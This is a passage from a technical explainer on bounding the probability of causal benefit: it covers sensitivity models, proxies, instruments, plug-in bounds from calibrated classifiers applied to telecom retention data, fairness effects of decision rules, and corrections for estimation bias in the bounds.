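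Peña puts the limits on outcome rates. Let m₁ and M₁ be the lowest and highest success rates with treatment among people with the same value of the hidden confounder, and let m₀ and M₀ be the corresponding rates without treatment. If we could compare people with equal motivation, attenders and non-attenders would do equally well on the course. The non-attenders' success rate on the course is then an average of rates between m₁ and M₁, which gives

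P(T=1, Y=1) + P(T=0)·m₁ ≤ P(Y1=1) ≤ P(T=1, Y=1) + P(T=0)·M₁

P(T=0, Y=1) + P(T=1)·m₀ ≤ P(Y0=1) ≤ P(T=0, Y=1) + P(T=1)·M₀.

Setting the lowest rates to 0 and the highest to 1 recovers the no-assumption bounds. Substituting these limits for the experimental rates in the Tian–Pearl formulas gives bounds on benefit.

In Peña's medical case, the survey data give an interval of 0 to about 0.78 for the probability of benefit. An epidemiologist with a rough idea of the four rates could narrow it to between 0.15 and 0.65, and knowing the rates exactly would narrow it to between 0.26 and 0.56. That is still wider than the 0.30 to 0.42 given by the true marginal probabilities, because the lowest and highest rates don't indicate how many people are in each group.

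The new upper bound improves on the survey's only if M₁ is below the failure rate of the untreated or m₀ is above the failure rate of the treated, although Peña states that it always improves. For the job course, these thresholds are 0.70 and 0.40. Since m₀ can't exceed the 30% employment rate of non-attenders, only M₁ can help. Even if we assume that no level of motivation would give an employment rate above 65% after the course, the upper bound on benefit falls only from 0.65 to 0.625.

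Another approach limits how strongly the hidden confounder affects the choice of treatment. The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, uses a number Λ ≥ 1. The odds of being treated (the probability of treatment divided by the probability of no treatment) may depend on a person's potential outcome, but only within a factor of Λ:

1/Λ ≤ odds(T=1 | X, Y1) / odds(T=1 | X) ≤ Λ,

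with the same condition for Y0. Dorn and Yap (2024), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators*, describe how it connects two familiar extremes. Λ = 1 is unconfoundedness, and as Λ grows without limit we return to the no-assumption bounds. They also show how a limit on these odds turns into a limit on the unseen outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome with success rate μ among the treated, the success rate that the untreated would have had with treatment lies between

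max{μ/Λ, 1 − Λ(1 − μ)} and min{Λμ, 1 − (1 − μ)/Λ}.

Suppose Λ = 1.5 in the job-course survey. Among attenders, 60% are employed, so between 40% and 73% of non-attenders would have been employed if they had taken the course. This puts P(Y1=1) between 0.50 and 0.67, and the same calculation puts P(Y0=1) between 0.25 and 0.375. The course would appear to raise employment by at least 12.5 points and to help at least 12.5% of people.

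The experiment showed that the course lowers employment. Without the course, 70% of attenders would have been employed, against 30% of non-attenders, so the true Λ is at least 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. We could not have learned from the survey that 1.5 was too low, so it is usually better to report the Λ at which a conclusion fails than to choose one value and defend it.

A small change in the assumed limit on confounding can also change the bounds greatly. In one of Dorn and Yap's simulations, the outcome can be arbitrarily large and a number c limits how far the hidden variable can shift the probability of treatment. The bounds are finite for c just below 0.1 and infinite just above it.

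### A measured proxy for the confounder

A proxy is a measured variable that partly reflects the hidden confounder. If the confounder is motivation, for example, a proxy might be whether people arrived on time for their first interview. Peña shows that one yes-or-no proxy can tighten the bounds on the probability of benefit computed from survey data, if the confounder also has only two values and the proxy is related to treatment and outcome only through the confounder.

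Under these conditions, adjusting for the proxy moves the success rate of the treated towards the true P(Y1=1) without overshooting it. If the proxy's observed associations with treatment and with success have the same sign, the treated group contains too many people who would do well, and the adjusted rate is an upper bound on P(Y1=1). If the signs differ, the adjusted rate is a lower bound.

In Peña's medical case, the proxy for minority-group membership is whether a patient sought help for an unrelated illness in the past year. Patients who did were treated less often and survived less often, so the adjusted survival rate of the treated is too high. The probability of benefit cannot exceed this rate, so its upper bound falls from about 0.78 to 0.45. The proxy helps mainly by revealing the direction of the bias, which lets us use the survival rate of the treated as an upper bound. Adjusting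 for the proxy changes little, because the raw survival rate among the treated is already 45%.

In 100,000 random distributions, the proxy narrowed the bounds 70% of the time, by an average of 0.17 when it did. Peña calls the bounds assumption-free because the direction of each pattern can be checked in the data. But we can't use the data to check that the confounder has only two values, or that the proxy has no other link to the outcome. For example, if punctuality is the proxy for motivation, employers may hire punctual people because they are punctual, whatever their motivation.

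Peña cites work in which a proxy with at least four values gives the exact probability of benefit when both experimental and observational data are available, and two such proxies give it with observational data alone.

### Instruments

An instrument is a variable that influences the treatment, is independent of the hidden confounder, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. Suppose a lottery had chosen half the population to receive a letter inviting them to the job course. Averaged over the people who did and didn't get a letter, the following figures match those in the original survey.

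| | Attended, employed | Attended, not employed | Stayed away, employed | Stayed away, not employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Not invited | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The no-assumption bounds hold in each row. Among the invited, P(Y1=1) lies between 0.38 and 0.38 + 0.30 = 0.68. Among the others, it lies between 0.22 and 0.92. Because the lottery makes P(Y1=1) the same in both rows, it must lie in both ranges, which means between 0.38 and 0.68. Similarly, P(Y0=1) lies between 0.25 and 0.55. The width of the range for the average effect shrinks from 1 to 0.60.

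The instrument lowers the upper bound on benefit only slightly, from 0.65 to 0.38 + 0.25 = 0.63. We can learn from the letter how people respond when it changes their attendance, but 60% of the population in this example would attend, or stay away, regardless, so we still see each of their outcomes only under the choice they would make anyway.

An instrument with more values can narrow the bounds further. In *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021) used an instrument with ten values and 1,000 records from a large stroke trial, which they filtered to imitate hidden confounding. The outcome was the patient's health after six months on a scale from 0 to 3. For the average outcome under aspirin alone, the simple bounds were 0.31 and 2.87. Their method narrowed them to 0.44 and 2.32, and the true value was 1.34.

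Instruments most often fail because they affect the outcome by a route other than the treatment. An invitation, for example, might encourage people to look for work even if they never attend. Data can sometimes refute the assumption that no such route exists, although textbooks often describe it as untestable. If the lower bound on P(Y1=1) in one row were higher than the upper bound in another, no single value could satisfy both. Cooper and colleagues reanalysed a study of bombing in the Vietnam War and found that the data conflicted with the instrument in this way. They also reanalysed a study that used a randomised get-out-the-vote campaign as an instrument to show that voting is habit-forming. The data no longer supported that claim if the campaign had even a slight direct effect on later voting.

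*Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* uses an instrument to recover the hidden confounder itself. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into a few hidden variables, learns a representation of whatever links treatment and outcome. A penalty keeps this representation independent of the instrument. Under suitable conditions, the representation matches the true confounder up to a relabelling of its values. Researchers can then adjust for it like any other covariate to obtain the marginal probabilities.

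These conditions are hard to meet. Injectivity requires different values of the confounder to produce different patterns in the data, and completeness requires the data to vary enough to reflect every aspect of the confounder. It is hard to see how yes-or-no records of attendance and employment could distinguish many levels of motivation. Even if both conditions held, we would learn only the marginal probabilities at each level of motivation, so we would still have to bound the share helped.

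### Causal diagrams and automated solvers

All of these assumptions restrict which populations are possible, so a computer can in principle find the bounds for any combination of them. The computation is harder if a hidden variable has infinitely many values. But Zhang and colleagues prove that when the observed variables have finitely many values, we can replace each hidden variable in any causal diagram with one that also has finitely many values, without changing any probability involving potential outcomes.

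If a hidden variable affects a yes-or-no treatment and a yes-or-no outcome, it needs at most eight values, one for each combination of the two treatment choices and the four response types. These values correspond to the eight unknowns in the job-course linear program. With a yes-or-no instrument, the treatment can respond to the instrument in four ways, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 values.

With one hidden variable of this kind, the program stays linear. When a diagram has several independent hidden variables that affect overlapping parts of it, the program has to multiply their probabilities, which makes it polynomial. Solving it exactly can take exponential time, so Zhang and colleagues approximate the bounds by sampling many models that fit the data. The resulting bounds can be too narrow, because the most extreme models may be rare and sampling can miss them.

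A causal diagram narrows the bounds only through the arrows it leaves out. In one test, the diagram contained only a treatment, an outcome and a hidden cause of both. The method bounded the probability of benefit between 0 and 0.68, the same range as the survey formula gives, although the true value was 0.19.

Because a complete diagram is a demanding requirement, Xie and Li allow partial ones. In another 1,000 random distributions, with one measured confounder and one mediator, the bounds for benefit had an average width of 0.283 when neither variable was used. Using the confounder reduced the width to 0.242, and adding the mediator reduced it to 0.231. This last reduction is small and relies on the untestable assumption of cross-world independence. Adding the mediator also makes the optimization problem nonconvex, so a solver may stop at a local maximum and report an upper bound that is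 too low.

Mediators narrow the bounds most when the whole effect passes through them. If a drug can prevent diabetes only by changing blood glucose, it can't help anyone whose glucose would be the same with and without it. In another invented study, Shu and colleagues use this fact to lower the upper bound on their three-part response pattern from 0.507 to 0.151. The gain disappears if the drug also has a direct effect. When each variable had three values, a mediator that carried only part of the effect narrowed the bounds in 0.04% of 100,000 random distributions, while a covariate narrowed them in 89%. With four values, such a mediator never narrowed them in 20 million draws.

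Cooper and colleagues built autobounds, the most practical of these tools. The user states the question, the diagram and any further assumptions, and the program searches for the lowest and highest answers that fit the data. It can also return the two populations that produce those answers, which helps the user judge whether either extreme is believable. If one is not, the user can add an assumption that rules it out.

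The program can also weaken an assumption gradually by letting it fail for a chosen share of people. Cooper and colleagues used autobounds to re-examine a study of racial bias in police use of force. They compared two assumptions behind the study's conclusions, one about bias in the decision to stop someone and one about how officers use force across different kinds of encounter. The conclusions depended much more on the assumption about stops, so evidence about who gets stopped would be more valuable to collect.

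## How are the bounds computed from trained classifiers?

To bound the share of people helped in each age group, we needed the group's employment rates with and without the course. With two groups, we can read these rates from a table. But if a phone company stores 145 facts about each customer, almost no two customers will be alike, so it can't count outcomes group by group. It can instead train a classifier, a model that takes a person's features and returns the probability of an outcome.

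Classifiers have two roles in this subject. An outcome classifier estimates the probability of an event, such as finding a job or cancelling a contract, and its errors carry over into the bounds. A decision rule is a classifier whose own outputs are the outcomes we study, such as a program that accepts or rejects job applicants. We don't need to estimate outcome probabilities for a decision rule, because we can run it on any application, including one we have altered. But we still don't know which features a female applicant would have had as a man, or a male applicant as a woman.

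### From two fitted probabilities to an interval

Verhelst and colleagues give an algorithm for outcome classifiers that applies when the treatment was random. For the share helped, the steps are:

1. Split the records at random into a training set and a test set.
2. On the training set, fit â(x), an estimate of P(Y=1 | T=0, X=x), and b̂(x), an estimate of P(Y=1 | T=1, X=x).
3. For each person in the test set, compute both probabilities, whichever treatment she received. Then compute a lower term, max{0, b̂(x) − â(x)}, and an upper term, min{b̂(x), 1 − â(x)}.
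4. Average the lower terms to get the lower bound, and the upper terms to get the upper bound.

This is a plug-in estimator because it uses fitted probabilities in the formula as if they were exact. Here is the calculation for an invented test set of four people from the job-course experiment.

| Person | Work without the course (â) | Work with it (b̂) | Lower term | Upper term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
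| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.2375 |

The average scores equal the experiment's two rates, which alone show only that the share helped is between 0 and 0.45. Each person adds to the width of the new interval in proportion to the smallest of â, b̂, 1 − â and 1 − b̂. Persons 3 and 4 add little because the classifier predicts their outcomes with near certainty. Verhelst and colleagues prove that the width shrinks to zero as the features come to determine both outcomes, and that the bounds equal the Fréchet bounds if the features carry no information about either outcome.

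The test set must be separate because a flexible model can partly memorise the people it was trained on. Its scores for them would be too close to 0 or 1, making the interval too narrow.

The bounds are valid if the classifier's scores are calibrated, even if the classifier isn't the best possible one. Calibration means, for example, that among people scored 0.40 without the course and 0.70 with it, 40% would have work without the course and 70% would with it, and that the same holds for every other pair of scores. The scores depend only on features recorded before the treatment, so the pair of scores is itself a covariate, and averaging bounds over the values of a covariate gives valid bounds. A cruder model with calibrated scores gives a wider but still valid interval.

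### Separate and calibrated scores

Many models built for marketing can't be used here. As *Uplift Regression* (2019) explains, they estimate the uplift, the difference between the two response probabilities, instead of each probability. The difference is enough to compute the lower term but not the upper one, which also depends on how common the outcome is. For example, if people have the same chance of work with or without the course, the course could help up to 50% of them when that chance is 50%, but at most 2% when it is 2%.

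Verhelst and colleagues therefore used an uplift random forest, which returns both probabilities, rather than the X-learner, which can be more accurate at estimating differences. They note that a T-learner, which trains one model on treated people and another on untreated people, would also work.

Calibration needs special care when one outcome is rare. In the telecom company's data, only about 4.3% of customers left, so a model predicting that everybody would stay would be right almost 96% of the time but useless. Verhelst and colleagues therefore used EasyEnsemble. It trains several models (ten in this case), each on all the customers who left and a random sample of the same size from those who stayed, and averages their predictions.

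Rebalancing distorts the scores. Let p be the true probability that a customer with certain features leaves, and w the share of staying customers that the sample keeps. Among customers with these features, the sample contains leavers and stayers in the ratio p to w(1 − p), so a model trained on it will return

p′ = p / (p + w(1 − p)).

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = w·p′ / (w·p′ + 1 − p′).

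In a fully balanced sample, w is the number of leavers divided by the number of stayers, here about 0.045. A customer whose true probability of leaving is 4.3% gets a score of 50%. The order of the customers doesn't change, so the raw scores are still good enough to decide whom to call first, but the bounds depend on their actual values. If a customer's raw score is 50% both with and without a call, the upper bound on the chance that a call would keep her is 50%. With the corrected scores, it is 4.3%.

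Verhelst and colleagues took their correction from *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues, 2015). The correction assumes that the scores are right for the rebalanced sample. *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* examines another option, fitting a logistic regression of the actual outcomes on the model's scores.

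### If a hidden confounder affects the treatment

The algorithm's second step relies on unconfoundedness, which randomisation guarantees. Running the algorithm on the attendance survey would give a false answer. Without any features, the scores would be 0.30 for non-attenders and 0.60 for attenders, and the algorithm would give bounds of 0.30 and 0.60 on the share helped, whereas the survey and the experiment together give bounds of 0 and 0.30. No calibration test on the survey would detect the error, because the scores exactly match the observed employment rates of the two groups.

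With a hidden confounder, we need the Tian–Pearl formulas, which use five probabilities for each set of features. Two classifiers trained on the experiment estimate â(x) and b̂(x). Three more, trained on the survey, estimate the probability of attending and the employment rates of attenders and non-attenders. For each person, the lower bound is the largest of the four lower terms and the upper bound is the smallest of the four upper terms. We then average the bounds as before.

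Classifiers trained on different samples can contradict each other. For people with certain features, the survey models might imply that 35% attend and have work, while the experimental model implies that only 30% would have work if everybody attended. These can't both be true, and the lower bound for such people can come out above the upper bound. If we have only the survey, we don't need to train a classifier, because covariates don't narrow the survey's bounds on benefit and we can compute those bounds by counting.

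### Simulated customers

Verhelst and colleagues first tested their bounds on 5,000 simulated populations, without training a classifier. For each simulated customer, they drew the probabilities of the four response types and summed them in pairs to get the true probabilities of leaving with and without contact. They then added noise, as if a model had estimated each probability from between 5 and 50 similar customers. The interval for the share of persuadable customers, who stay only if the company contacts them, was 12.6 percentage points wide on average, compared with 24.9 points for the Fréchet interval.

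This halving may not hold for real data because it depends on how well the simulated features predict the outcomes, which Verhelst and colleagues set through a parameter. Their sensitivity analysis also shows that noise in the scores makes the interval artificially narrow.

Verhelst and colleagues also propose a single estimate of the share helped. They assume that Y1 and Y0 are independent among people with the same features, and take the average of b̂(x)(1 − â(x)). This gives about 0.16 for the four people in the table. In the simulations, the estimate's typical error was 6.4 points, compared with 5.9 points for the midpoint of the interval, an estimate they call naive.

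### A telecom company's retention campaigns

The real data come from six campaigns that Orange Belgium ran over six months in 2019 and 2020. A separate model predicted which customers were most likely to leave, and the company randomly chose about two thirds of them to receive a call offering a better tariff. The data cover 11,268 customers and 145 features, such as the tariff plan and the number of calls to customer service. In the control group, 4.85% of customers left, compared with 4.03% of those the company tried to call.

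The probabilities of leaving, s0(x) without a call and s1(x) with one, are easier to work with here. The share of persuadable customers is at least the average of max{0, s0(x) − s1(x)} and at most the average of min{s0(x), 1 − s1(x)}. The first three columns of figures below, in per cent, are from Verhelst and colleagues. The last column comes from applying the Fréchet inequalities to the raw leaving rates.

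| Customer type | Single estimate | Bounds using features | Reported Fréchet bounds | Fréchet bounds from raw rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadable (stays only if called) | 4.29 | 0.52 to 4.49 | 0 to 4.49 | 0.82 to 4.85 |
| Do-not-disturb (leaves only if called) | 4.39 | 0.62 to 4.60 | 0.11 to 4.60 | 0 to 4.03 |
| Lost cause (leaves either way) | 0.20 | 0 to 3.98 | 0 to 4.49 | 0 to 4.03 |
| Sure thing (stays either way) | 91.12 | 90.91 to 94.89 | 90.91 to 95.40 | 91.12 to 95.15 |

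The lower bound of 0.52% for persuadable customers can't be right for this sample. Calls reduced the leaving rate by 0.82 points, so at least 0.82% of customers must be persuadable, and using features to compute the exact lower bound can only raise that figure.

The reported Fréchet bounds show that the problem lies in the fitted scores. When leaving is rare, the Fréchet upper bound for persuadable customers is the leaving rate without a call, and the upper bound for do-not-disturb customers is the leaving rate with one. The reported values, 4.49% and 4.60%, must therefore be averages of the fitted scores. The raw rates are 4.85% without a call and 4.03% with one, so a call slightly raises the chance of leaving in the fitted model, while the raw leaving rate is lower among called customers. The single estimate for do-not-disturb customers, 4.39%, is higher than the 4.03% of called customers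 who left for any reason.

Verhelst and colleagues don't comment on the mismatch. The forest may have blurred the difference between the two groups, or the correction for rebalancing may have been imperfect. The anonymised data and the code are public, so it should be possible to find out. The raw difference is uncertain by about 0.8 points in either direction, so the true share of persuadable customers could be below 0.82%. But the fitted scores are a poor summary of what happened in these campaigns. In any randomised study, one can check for such a mismatch by comparing each score's average with the observed rate in the corresponding group.

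Even with perfect scores, the features would probably have lowered the upper bound very little, because for almost all customers the chance of leaving was too low for s0(x) + s1(x) to exceed 1. Random errors in the scores can falsely raise the lower bound by making it look as if calls help some customers and drive others away.

Verhelst and colleagues conclude that the company should have called at most 505 customers instead of about 7,500. Assuming that a call costs €1 and a retained customer is worth €120, they estimate that the campaigns lost €130 and that calling only the persuadable customers could have earned €57,477. This figure uses their single estimate of 4.29%, or 483 customers. Their bounds of 58 and 505 customers give a range of about €6,900 to €60,100. To earn this money, the company would have needed to know which customers to call, and Verhelst and colleagues acknowledge that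 their results don't show this.

### What it takes to get a single number

Verhelst and Bontempi (2026), in *Identifying counterfactual probabilities using bivariate distributions and uplift modeling*, propose a different way to get a single number. Each person has a probability of belonging to each of the four response types, and these probabilities add up to 1. Verhelst and Bontempi assume that the four probabilities vary across the population according to a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter for each type. Each score is the sum of two of the four probabilities, so the scores jointly follow a bivariate beta distribution. They fit its four parameters to the scores from an uplift model. The estimated share of each response type is then its parameter divided by the sum of all four.

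Choosing a Dirichlet distribution adds an assumption that the experiment can't test, although they write that the method needs no causal assumptions beyond those of uplift modelling. Under this distribution, the correlation between a person's two potential outcomes equals the correlation between the two scores across people. The second correlation can be computed from the scores, but the first can't be measured from any data, so a good fit to the scores doesn't support the assumption that they are equal.

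The bounds can sometimes refute the assumption that the potential outcomes have the same correlation as the scores. In the four-person table, the correlation between the scores is about 0.69. If the potential outcomes had that correlation too, the course would help about 5% of people. The lower bound is 7.5%, so the assumption must be false for a population with those scores.

In simulations that satisfied the assumption, the typical error for population shares was about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for the midpoint of the bounds. In other simulations, based on normally distributed features, the errors were about 0.2 and 14 points. Verhelst and Bontempi say that squared error improved by about two orders of magnitude in both kinds of simulation, but for predictions about individuals in the simulations that satisfied the assumption, the average squared error fell only from 0.0023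 to 0.0018. Three more flexible versions, which allow for noisy scores or a richer dependence between the four probabilities, performed much like the basic one.

### When the classifier makes the decision

Chikahara and colleagues use a classifier as a decision rule. Let c(a, q, d, m) be the probability that a program accepts an applicant of gender a (1 for men, 0 for women) with qualifications q, d children and physical strength m. To measure the path-specific effect in which strength is the only fair route, they need two probabilities, P(Y(0)=1) and P(Y(1, D(1), M(0))=1).

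P(Y(0)=1) is the acceptance rate if every applicant were a woman. We can run the program on the women's files, but women may have different qualifications from applicants in general. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this. If women are one fifth of the applicants with certain qualifications, each of them counts five times, once for herself and four times for the men with the same qualifications. With n applicants, the estimate is

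(1/n) Σ c(0, qᵢ, dᵢ, mᵢ) / P̂(A=0 | qᵢ),

where the sum runs over the women.

For P(Y(1, D(1), M(0))=1), the program should treat everyone as a man, with the number of children they would have as a man and the strength they would have as a woman. If no hidden variable links gender, children and strength, and the number of children doesn't affect strength, this probability is

Σ c(1, q, d, m) · P(q) · P(d | A=1, q) · P(m | A=0, q, d),

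where the sum runs over all values of q, d and m. Men with features q, d and m make up a share P(q) · P(A=1 | q) · P(d | A=1, q) · P(m | A=1, q, d) of all applicants. To turn a sum over the men's files into the desired probability, we divide one product by the other, so each man gets the weight

P(m | A=0, q, d) / [P(A=1 | q) · P(m | A=1, q, d)].

Strength can take many values, which makes its distribution hard to estimate. Bayes' rule replaces it with probabilities of gender:

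weight = [P(A=1 | q, d) · P(A=0 | q, d, m)] / [P(A=1 | q) · P(A=0 | q, d) · P(A=1 | q, d, m)].

Chikahara and colleagues adapted this estimator from a 2014 paper by Martin Huber. It requires three models that predict gender. The first uses qualifications, the second adds children, and the third adds strength. They also applied the estimator to census data on income, where the effect of gender through marital status counts as unfair. There they fit logistic regressions that predict gender, the first from age and nationality, the second adding marital status, and the third adding education and occupation.

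The first hiring table, which leaves out qualifications and children, provides a check. In it, 30% of women and 50% of men are strong, and 80% of strong men and 40% of other men get the job. Strong men get a relative weight of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and other men get 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The weighted acceptance rate is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, the same figure as before.

When recruiters made the decisions, the figure of 0.52 depended on cross-world independence. Without that assumption, the interval ran from 0.2 to 0.7. Now suppose a program makes the decisions from gender and strength alone, using a random number generator to accept 80% of strong men and 40% of the others. The random numbers are unrelated to anyone's strength, so cross-world independence holds by construction and 0.52 is exact.

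Weighting works only if every combination of features occurs among both men and women. The models that predict gender from those features must also be calibrated, because the weights divide by the predicted probabilities. If only 2% of people with a certain man's features are men, his weight should include a factor of 50, but a model that estimates 1% makes that factor 100.

### Putting the classifier into the mediator bounds

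For the graph in which a hidden variable affects both manual work R and the decision, Chikahara and colleagues use the bounds of Miles and colleagues, with the classifier's output c(1, m, r) in place of P(Y=1 | A=1, M=m, R=r). For each level of strength m, they compute

q̂ₘ = Σᵣ c(1, m, r) · P̂(R=r | A=1)

and put it into the earlier formula in place of qₘ, together with an estimate of P(M=m | A=0). To get q̂ₘ, we can take the men's files, set the strength in each to m, run the program and average its outputs. Chikahara and colleagues suggest fitting models, such as logistic regressions or neural networks, for the distributions of M and R. With few values of M and no other covariates, counting is enough.

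These bounds are valid for a decision rule but can be much too wide. Suppose the program accepts men at the rates in the earlier manual-work example. The formula again gives an interval from 0.2 to 0.7. The hidden variable in that example was family contacts. If the program has no information about contacts, they can't affect its decision, though they can still affect who does manual work. We can then use the narrower calculation that previously applied only without the hidden variable, provided that strength depends on nothing hidden that also affects manual work. This gives an interval from 0.51 to 0.53.

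This interval counts the effect of gender through manual work as unfair. If only the direct effect is unfair, as Chikahara and colleagues assume in this case, bounds are unnecessary, because we can change the gender in the women's files to male, leave strength and manual work as they are, and run the program again. In the example, 20% of women have done manual work. With their gender changed, the program would accept 81% of these women and 30% of the others, so the overall acceptance rate would be 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.402. The full interval from 0.2 to 0.7 is relevant only if the classifier estimates how human recruiters decide, because recruiters may know about an applicant's contacts.

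The models needed for each calculation are as follows.

| Quantity | Models to fit |
|---|---|
| Benefit, random treatment | P(Y=1 given T=0, x) and P(Y=1 given T=1, x) |
| Benefit, experiment and confounded survey | The same two from the experiment; from the survey, P(T=1 given x) and the outcome probability under each treatment |
| P(Y(0)=1) for a decision rule, by weighting | P(A given q) |
| P(Y(1, D(1), M(0))=1) for a decision rule, by weighting | P(A given q), P(A given q, d) and P(A given q, d, m) |
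| P(Y(1, M(0))=1), by the mediator bounds | P(M given A=0) and P(R given A=1); also P(Y=1 given A=1, m, r) if people make the decisions |

For a decision rule, the fitted models all describe the applicants, not the program. A developer who changes the program can therefore keep the models and weights and only has to run the new version on the files.

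## How do estimation errors distort the bounds, and how are they corrected?

The plug-in algorithm treats a classifier's scores as exact, but errors in the scores bias the bounds even when those errors average to zero. They tend to make the estimated interval too narrow, so that it excludes values the data allow.

### Noise in a maximum or a minimum

Suppose everyone has a 50% chance of work, whether or not they take the job course. The true bounds on the share of people the course helps are max{0, 0.5 − 0.5} = 0 and min{0.5, 1 − 0.5} = 0.5. Now suppose a classifier estimates each probability 0.1 too high for half the people and 0.1 too low for the other half, and its errors in the two probabilities are independent, so there are four groups of equal size.

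| Estimated chance with the course (b̂) | Estimated chance without it (â) | max{0, b̂ − â} | min{b̂, 1 − â} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average: 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The estimated interval runs from 0.05 to 0.45 instead of from 0 to 0.5. The difference b̂ − â is right on average, but the maximum replaces negative differences with 0 and keeps positive ones. The minimum is too low if either of its terms is too low, and too high only if both are too high.

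Scoring a million people instead of four would give the same 0.05 and 0.45. Comparing the average scores with the observed employment rates, which exposed the problem in the telecom data, would not help here because both averages are exactly right.

The bias arises when the terms of a bound are close together. In the earlier split by age, the older half had a 20% chance of work with the course and a 60% chance without it. Errors of 10 percentage points could not change which of that group's terms is largest or smallest, so its estimated bounds would be right on average. But Deja notes that when two terms are equal, the bias stays about as large as the standard error at every sample size. The bias also grows with the number of groups, because each group's maximum and minimum include that group's own noise.

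### Why the groups must be coarse

Counting outcomes within groups does not avoid the problem. If a group contains 25 people who were sent on the course and 25 who were not, and both true rates are 50%, each observed rate has a standard error of 0.1, the size of the errors in the table. Making the error and the bias ten times smaller requires 2,500 people in each arm.

Few detailed groups have enough records for a precise estimate. In *Learning Probabilities of Causation from Finite Population Data*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2022) simulated five million experimental and five million observational records with 15 observed yes-or-no features. Each data set had an average of about 150 records for each of the 32,768 combinations of features. Only 529 combinations, or 1.6%, appeared more than 1,300 times in both data sets, as they required for precision.

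Li and colleagues computed the Tian–Pearl bounds for those 529 combinations and trained a small neural network on 423 of them to predict the bounds for the others. Its average error was 0.078 for the lower bound and 0.137 for the upper bound. They consider this acceptable for such a small training set, but the errors can go in either direction, so a predicted interval may exclude the true probability. The network was also trained only on common combinations, and rare ones may follow a different pattern.

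So we can either fit a model to detailed features and correct for its errors, or form a few large groups.

### Correcting the term that sets the bound

The binding term is the one that sets a bound, meaning the smallest term of an upper bound or the largest term of a lower bound. For the upper bound on benefit, the two terms are θ1(x) = b(x), the chance of a good outcome with treatment, and θ0(x) = 1 − a(x), the chance of a bad outcome without it. *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* proposes a doubly robust estimator, which selects the smaller fitted term for each person and then corrects it with observed outcomes. The paper writes it for distribution functions. For benefit it becomes

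(1/n) Σ { θ̂_d(xᵢ) + [1(Tᵢ = d) / π̂_d(xᵢ)] · (Zᵢ − θ̂_d(xᵢ)) }.

Here d is the treatment whose term has the smaller fitted value for person i, and π̂_d(x) is the estimated probability of receiving that treatment. The indicator 1(Tᵢ = d) is 1 if the person received it and 0 otherwise. Zᵢ is 1 if the event in the selected term happened (a good outcome for d = 1, a bad outcome for d = 0).

For the people in the first row of the table, θ̂1 is 0.6 and θ̂0 is 0.4, so we select d = 0. In an experiment, a coin toss keeps half of these people off the course. Half of those kept off have no work, so among them Z exceeds the fitted 0.4 by 0.1 on average. Dividing by π = 0.5 makes up for the people who attended, whose outcomes we can't use here. The correction averages 0.1 and raises the estimate from 0.4 to the true 0.5. It does the same for the other three groups, so the estimated upper bound is 0.5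 on average.

The correction works only if it uses outcomes that the classifier was not trained on. Researchers usually ensure this by cross-fitting, in which they split the data into two halves, train a classifier on each half, compute the correction on the other half, and average the results.

The estimator is doubly robust because the error that remains after the correction depends on the product of the errors in θ̂ and π̂, so it is small if either model is accurate. In an experiment, researchers know the treatment probabilities, and this part of the error disappears. The correction can't undo the selection of the wrong term, however, and the margin condition limits how much damage that can do. It requires constants C and α > 0 such that

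P(|θ1(X) − θ0(X)| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α for every t > 0.

This condition allows only a few people to have two nearly equal terms, and a larger α means fewer of them. Suppose no fitted probability is wrong by more than e. We can then select the wrong term only for people whose terms differ by at most 2e. They make up at most C(2e)^α of the population, and each adds at most 2e to the error, so the total error is at most C(2e)^(1+α).

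For the usual confidence intervals to work, this total must shrink faster than the sampling error, which is proportional to n^(−1/2). The paper therefore requires two rates:

- the largest error in θ̂ must shrink faster than n^(−1/(2(1+α)));
- the product of the typical (root-mean-square) errors in θ̂ and π̂ must shrink faster than n^(−1/2).

With α = 1, the largest error has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), which is a realistic aim for many models. As α approaches 0, the required rate approaches n^(−1/2), which flexible models can't achieve. Even for larger α, the requirement is demanding because it applies to the largest error across all kinds of people, and most machine-learning methods control only the average error. According to the paper, meeting it may take specially designed estimators.

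### A smooth substitute for the minimum

Near a tie, a tiny change in the scores can switch the selection from one term to the other. The same paper offers a way around this, the log-sum-exp function, which replaces the minimum of two terms u and v with

g(u, v) = −(1/t) · log(e^(−tu) + e^(−tv)).

The analyst chooses the number t, which controls how closely g follows the minimum. For each person, the estimator now corrects both terms, giving more weight to the smaller one, instead of selecting just one.

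The function g lies below the minimum by at most (log 2)/t, and by exactly that much when the terms are equal. If both terms are 0.5 and t is 10, g is about 0.431. An upper bound that is 0.069 too low isn't valid, so we add (log 2)/t to g. The smooth version of the maximum in the lower bound lies above the true maximum by up to the same amount, so we subtract (log 2)/t there. In the example with errors of 0.1, the corrected estimate with t = 10 averages 0.447, and adding 0.069 gives 0.516, slightly above the true 0.5.

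With t fixed, the method needs no margin condition, and the typical errors in θ̂ and π̂ only need to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). However, the gap of (log 2)/t does not shrink as the data grow. Letting t grow faster than √n would remove the gap, but the errors in θ̂ would then have to shrink faster than n^(−1/2), which even a correctly specified simple model does not achieve. A fixed t, such as 100, seems more practical, although the interval may then be 0.007 too wide at each end.

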